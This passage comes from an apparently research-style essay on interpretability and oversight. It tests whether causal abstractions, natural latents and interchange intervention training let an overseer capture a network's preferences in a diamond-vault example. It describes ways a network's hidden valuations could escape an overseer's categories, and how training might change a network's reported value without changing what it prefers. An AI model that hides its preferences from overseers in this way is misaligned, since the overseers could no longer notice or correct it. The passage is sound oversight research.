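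Real readouts vary continuously, so nearly every fine state might need its own cell. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may be barely coarser than the original states. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) extends the method to continuous outcomes by sorting them into bins. For a readout between 0 and 1, bins of width 0.1 could split each of the overseer's categories into up to ten cells.

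They also prove that approximate groupings exist, in which large parts of a cell have nearly the same average effect as the whole cell. That condition doesn't cover small parts, so a few exceptional states, such as replicas, could remain in the "occupied" cell.

Kinney and Watson (2020) argue in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that the categories should depend on what an agent wants. In their example, smoking Marlboro and smoking other brands have almost the same effect on lifespan, but the original causal feature learning method puts them in separate categories. It also merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because the two are equally likely whichever choice the agent makes.

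Kinney and Watson instead merge outcomes only if the agent values them equally, and they sort actions into two groups, the best and the rest. Not smoking has an expected utility of 1,947, compared with 1,772 for Marlboro and 1,729 for other brands, so both kinds of smoking fall into the second group. Applied to the vault, this rule would group replicas with empty vaults, since neither is the best state. The overseer could still choose a genuine diamond when one is available, but if none is, the overseer could no longer tell that a replica is worth 0.2 more than an empty vault.

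Testing every fine state would take too many interventions. Chalupka and colleagues prove that states which predict the same outcome in ordinary data almost always have the same effect when someone sets them, so one intervention per group of such states is enough.

"Almost always" means the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probability distributions. Kinney and Watson point out that this is reassuring only if volume reflects how likely we are to meet each distribution. Training doesn't pick networks at random, and a network might systematically offset a difference at one location with a difference elsewhere. We would therefore use the theorem to decide where to start, and then test several states from each group.

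### Understanding the new category

The method labels states but doesn't describe them. In the vault example, the overseer would learn that there are two kinds of occupied vault, worth 1 and 0.2, but would still have to work out how they differ.

Looking at examples can help show what a category represents. In the experiment on cities, descriptions of the autoencoder's features gave only weak hints about what each bucket had in common, while the lists of cities made it obvious. Chalupka and colleagues also trained a program to make the smallest change to an image that would move it into another category. Over twenty rounds of testing and retraining, the share of changes that failed to affect the behaviour fell from nearly 40% to about 6%. By then the program had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and leave vertical ones alone, so anyone comparing the images before and after could see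 what the category was.

This works only if people can see the relevant difference. A genuine diamond and a replica produce the same footage, so comparing footage would not tell them apart. People might see the difference in the sequences of actions that led to each state, but in the SmartVault those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow.

The overseer could still use the new category without understanding it, by preferring whichever kind of vault the network values more. We think this would be a mistake if the overseer is meant to supervise the network. If the network valued replicas above genuine diamonds, the new category would carry that preference just as accurately, and the overseer could not notice.

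### Categories that different models share

A category based on one network's readout may not suit the next network. The natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell offer a different basis for choosing categories, one that doesn't depend on the details of any particular model. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent for two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent.
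- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone determines Λ, and so does *X*₂ alone.

One theorem covers two agents who make the same predictions and whose hidden variables both satisfy mediation. The first agent can guarantee that its variable is a function of the second's if and only if its variable also satisfies redundancy.

Redundancy is sufficient because the second agent's variable has to contain everything the two observations share, which includes any redundant variable. It is necessary because the second agent might use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its hidden variable, so the first agent's variable has to be computable from each one alone.

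Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale, and replicas weigh the same as genuine diamonds. "Occupied" is then a natural latent for the two readings, because each reading reveals whether the vault is occupied and the readings are otherwise unrelated. If a network predicts both readings and has a state that accounts for the relation between them, that state must determine whether the vault is occupied. An overseer can therefore expect other networks that meet these conditions to have a counterpart of "occupied".

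However, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about preferences, because utilities don't appear in it. It would still hold if the network valued replicas at −50. It guarantees a map from the network's states to the overseer's category, but preferences are lossless only if the network also assigns the same value to all states that the map puts in the same category.

This does follow if the network's own variable is also a natural latent for the same observations. Each variable then determines the other, so any objective that depends only on the network's variable carries over. The network's three-valued state in the vault is not a natural latent, because neither the camera nor the scale can distinguish a replica from a genuine diamond.

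The approximate version of the theorem doesn't help either, because it measures error in bits of uncertainty. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The batches almost always have the same majority result, and the theorem shows that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result. By our calculation, knowing whether the vault is occupied leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the network's state. That uncertainty includes whether the diamond is real or a replica, a difference worth 0.8.

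A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each observation reveals on its own and that accounts for all the dependence between them. The overseer has some control over this because they choose the observations. If they used two separate, reliable tests of whether a stone is genuine instead of a camera and a scale, the natural latent would distinguish all three states of the vault.

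### Training the network to fit the category

Developers can also change the network instead of the category. Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to do this, interchange intervention training, in the same paper as IIA. Each training step runs an interchange intervention, compares the result with the coarse model's prediction, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. The patched run depends on both the base and source inputs, so the adjustment also changes how the network processes the source input. If the training loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the coarse model is a causal abstraction of the network.

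In the first experiment, each image contained four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The test images had certain digits in positions where those digits never appeared in training.

| Training method | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
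| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, with swaps between positions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Interchange, without swaps between positions | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

Most of the improvement on new combinations came from swapping between positions, whether in the images or in the activations. On a language task, however, training on extra examples gave BERT perfect accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), while interchange training brought both close to 100%. Interchange training worked best when the researchers assigned the variable to the sixth layer or later. In a navigation task, a model trained with interchange training alone got only 0.26% of the commands that required a new direction right.

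These networks were small by current standards, and later work has mostly used the method for specialized purposes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to type 1 diabetes. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to explain classifiers and describes it as ensuring that one model mirrors another's internal decisions.

That description is too strong for networks that have only passed sampled tests. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to carry out known programs until IIA reached 100%. Parts that had no assigned role in the program still affected the output, because the training had never swapped them.

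For example, suppose a network should compute 3*x* + 2 and does so by adding three parts: 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*. If only the first part has an assigned role, every swap of that part gives the right answer because the other two cancel, but swapping the second part alone changes the output.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for any change in output caused by swapping an unassigned part. After this stricter training, swapping the unassigned parts or replacing their activations with averages had little effect, but setting their activations to zero still had an effect. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the networks don't follow the programs entirely, although researchers generally consider zeroing an unreliable test.

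The stricter method can also fail to produce a working network. In the latest follow-up, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), researchers tried it on 30 more programs. They discarded 21 of the resulting networks because they didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. Another program took too long to compile, which left eight networks.

Successful training could leave the overseer of the vault worse off than failed training. To make "occupied" pass with a value of 1, training would have to raise the readout for a replica from 0.2 to 1. The preference error would fall to zero because the network would no longer value a genuine diamond above a replica. Training makes more sense when the network draws a distinction that the overseer rejects, such as valuing a diamond on the left of the vault more than one on the right. The overseer should therefore decide which distinctions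 matter before training the network to ignore any.

### Training to pass the test

A network trained to pass a test may provide weaker evidence when it passes. If IIA is 100% over every intervention on the list, the abstraction holds however the network was trained. But researchers test only a sample of interventions, and Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports the coarse model only on the pairs tested. Training on such pairs makes it riskier to extend the result to others. In the digit experiment, training without swaps between positions gave the highest IIA on the training images and the lowest on the test images.

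*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in interchange intervention training, the researcher supplies the coarse model and imposes it on the network. A high score afterwards is evidence that the training worked, but not that the network would have used those categories otherwise.

We think the objection is a reason to keep some tests out of training, not to avoid the method. The overseer could reserve new combinations of inputs, swaps at unassigned locations and a different way of disabling parts of the network for testing. For preferences, the most important test to reserve is a second value readout, because training might change the first one without changing the network's choices. For example, developers could train on a reported value and then test whether the network would exchange the vault's contents for something it values at 0.5. If it still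 keeps genuine diamonds and exchanges replicas, the training has changed what the network reports but not what it prefers.
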